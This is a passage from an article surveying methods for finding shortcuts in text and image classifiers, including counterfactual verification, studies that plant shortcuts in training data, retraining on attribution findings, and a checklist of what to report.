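| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

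A strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence of this, but it is weak support. The average fall was close to the one for negation, and the test had only 27 pairs of texts, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

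The verification step also lacks a control edit that rewrites a text but keeps the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits can change other properties of the text and often remove several patterns together, so the measured fall in probability may exceed the effect of one pattern. Comparing the classifiers helps a little. They were tested on the same edited texts, and for three patterns only BERT's probability fell reliably, so the rewriting alone doesn't lower every classifier's confidence.

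On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, UNMASK verified all ten patterns for both classifiers. Six involved words for religion, race or sexual orientation. The largest effect, about 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably legitimate evidence of toxicity. After the procedure shows that a classifier uses a pattern, a person still has to decide whether that use is appropriate.

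On IMDB, UNMASK tested eight patterns and verified none, with an average change of 0.67 points. The ten top-ranked patterns were all lists of sentiment words like "terrible" and "superb". The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the result shows that the classifier doesn't depend on those particular words, not that it ignores sentiment words in general.

Numerical ratings weren't among the ten patterns, but this doesn't contradict the evidence from MiCE, because UNMASK never tested them. GPT-4o may not have proposed them, or they may have ranked too low, since the ranking favors common patterns. A rare feature can therefore be missed here, much as it can be in an average of attribution scores.

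The verified patterns helped correct classifiers. Retraining raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test set where shared words are misleading, from 52.4% to 65.0%. A full discovery run on MNLI cost about $10 in language-model fees. Ravuru and Srivastava compared their discovery method with word statistics and with unfiltered suggestions from a language model, but not with pooled attributions, so it remains unclear whether their method or pooled attributions would find more real shortcuts.

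### Planted shortcuts

Nobody knows all the shortcuts an ordinary classifier uses, so researchers test explanations by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of images. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added it to images predicted as other classes and measured the percentage whose prediction changed to the shortcut's class. They counted a classifier as relying on the shortcut if this was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10%. This is the same kind of test as reversing a rating.

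They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. The table gives the similarity for images with the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Hands, relies on the tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on the tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
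| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier relied on it, and on the dog photographs the two cases were almost indistinguishable. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run the flip test, but it isn't evidence of reliance by itself. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

An analyst who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at an image that contains one. To study this, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The median rating for classifiers with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. It was also 3 when participants knew about the possible shortcuts in advance. The maps seem to have made people less sure, but didn't lead them to reject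 the classifier.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) studies the same situation but argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect shortcuts nobody suspected. Its method, like that of Adebayo and colleagues, compares explanations from classifiers with and without the shortcut. An auditor usually has only one classifier and so can't make that comparison.

People did somewhat better with text in a small study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. Nine graduate students looked for planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in misclassified reviews, and could try their own inputs on the classifier. They identified 31.6% of the planted words with integrated gradients and 47.0% with a method that highlights words in the most influential training examples. The students knew there was a shortcut to find, which makes the task easier than a real audit.

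A planted shortcut can have a large effect even when it is very rare. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When the names were placed in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on test reviews where the name contradicted the sentiment. At 1%, the classifier got every such review wrong. LIME and a new method based on the model's attention heads were both better than integrated gradients at distinguishing these names from random names.

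Unlike attributions, counterfactuals can reveal a shortcut that is missing from the input. Ross and colleagues planted the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer in 10% of RACE's training data. The resulting classifier was 84% accurate, the same as the original, so accuracy didn't reveal the shortcut. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained "interesting to note that". This result also needs a control. If the editor was trained on the altered data too, it might have written the phrase for any classifier, and Ross and colleagues don't report how often the phrase appeared in edits for the original classifier.

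### Training on the findings

Developers can use attributions to change a classifier as well as to describe it. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues look for image regions whose removal pushes the prediction towards a competing class. Their search runs the classifier repeatedly and doesn't use gradients. They replace the regions with a blurred or averaged version of the image, keep the correct label, and add the result to the training data. A classifier that recognised swans only by their heads would then have to learn from the neck and wings too.

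For a classifier based on CLIP, an image model, this raised accuracy from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. But a ResNet-101 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 79.01% to 78.93%.

Most of CLIP's improvement came from how the regions were filled. The region search raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.9 points, and Chen and colleagues' special filling added another 4.8. Their comparison doesn't include randomly chosen regions with the same filling, so the attribution's share could be smaller still. Gradient-based regions helped even less. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, ordinary Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 89.5% to 90.0%, while a counterfactual version lowered it to 89.1%.

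This kind of training also weakens whatever the classifier currently relies on, whether that is a shortcut or good evidence. A developer who wants to remove a particular shortcut should first use a flip test to confirm that the classifier relies on it, then repeat the test after retraining.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the analysis and judge how broadly the claim applies. The last column gives an example of this detail for an invented study of film reviews.

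| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact classifier, and whether the claim covers retrained copies | One RoBERTa-large classifier, 96% accurate |
| Inputs | How many, how chosen, and how common the feature is | 400 held-out reviews with a rating; 5% of all reviews have one |
| Score | The attribution method, its settings and how it was pooled | Integrated gradients, 50 steps; share of reviews with the rating in the top five words |
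| Output differentiated | The logit, probability, loss or margin | Predicted logit minus contrast logit |
| Baseline | The reference input and its predicted class | For each review, a real review that the classifier puts in the contrast class |
| Editor | The model, its training data and the number of attempts | T5-base, trained on the classifier's training reviews, 15 drafts |
| Mask size | The number or share of features, and whether it could grow | 10% of words, fixed |
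| Flip rate of the search | The result for the top-scored mask and for control masks | 81%; random masks of the same size, 74% |
| Confirming test | The result of changing only the suspected feature, and of a matched control edit | Reversed rating, 34%; rating changed without reversing it, 2% |
| Stability | What changed, the measure and the result | Ten paraphrases per review; the rating stayed in the mask in 91% of cases |
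| Failures | Inputs without a counterfactual, unreadable edits and excluded cases, all counted in the totals | 76 of 400 reviews never flipped; 9 of the successful edits were unreadable |

The results in the example would justify saying that reversing the rating changes this classifier's decision in about a third of the reviews that contain one, but not that the classifier judges reviews by their ratings.
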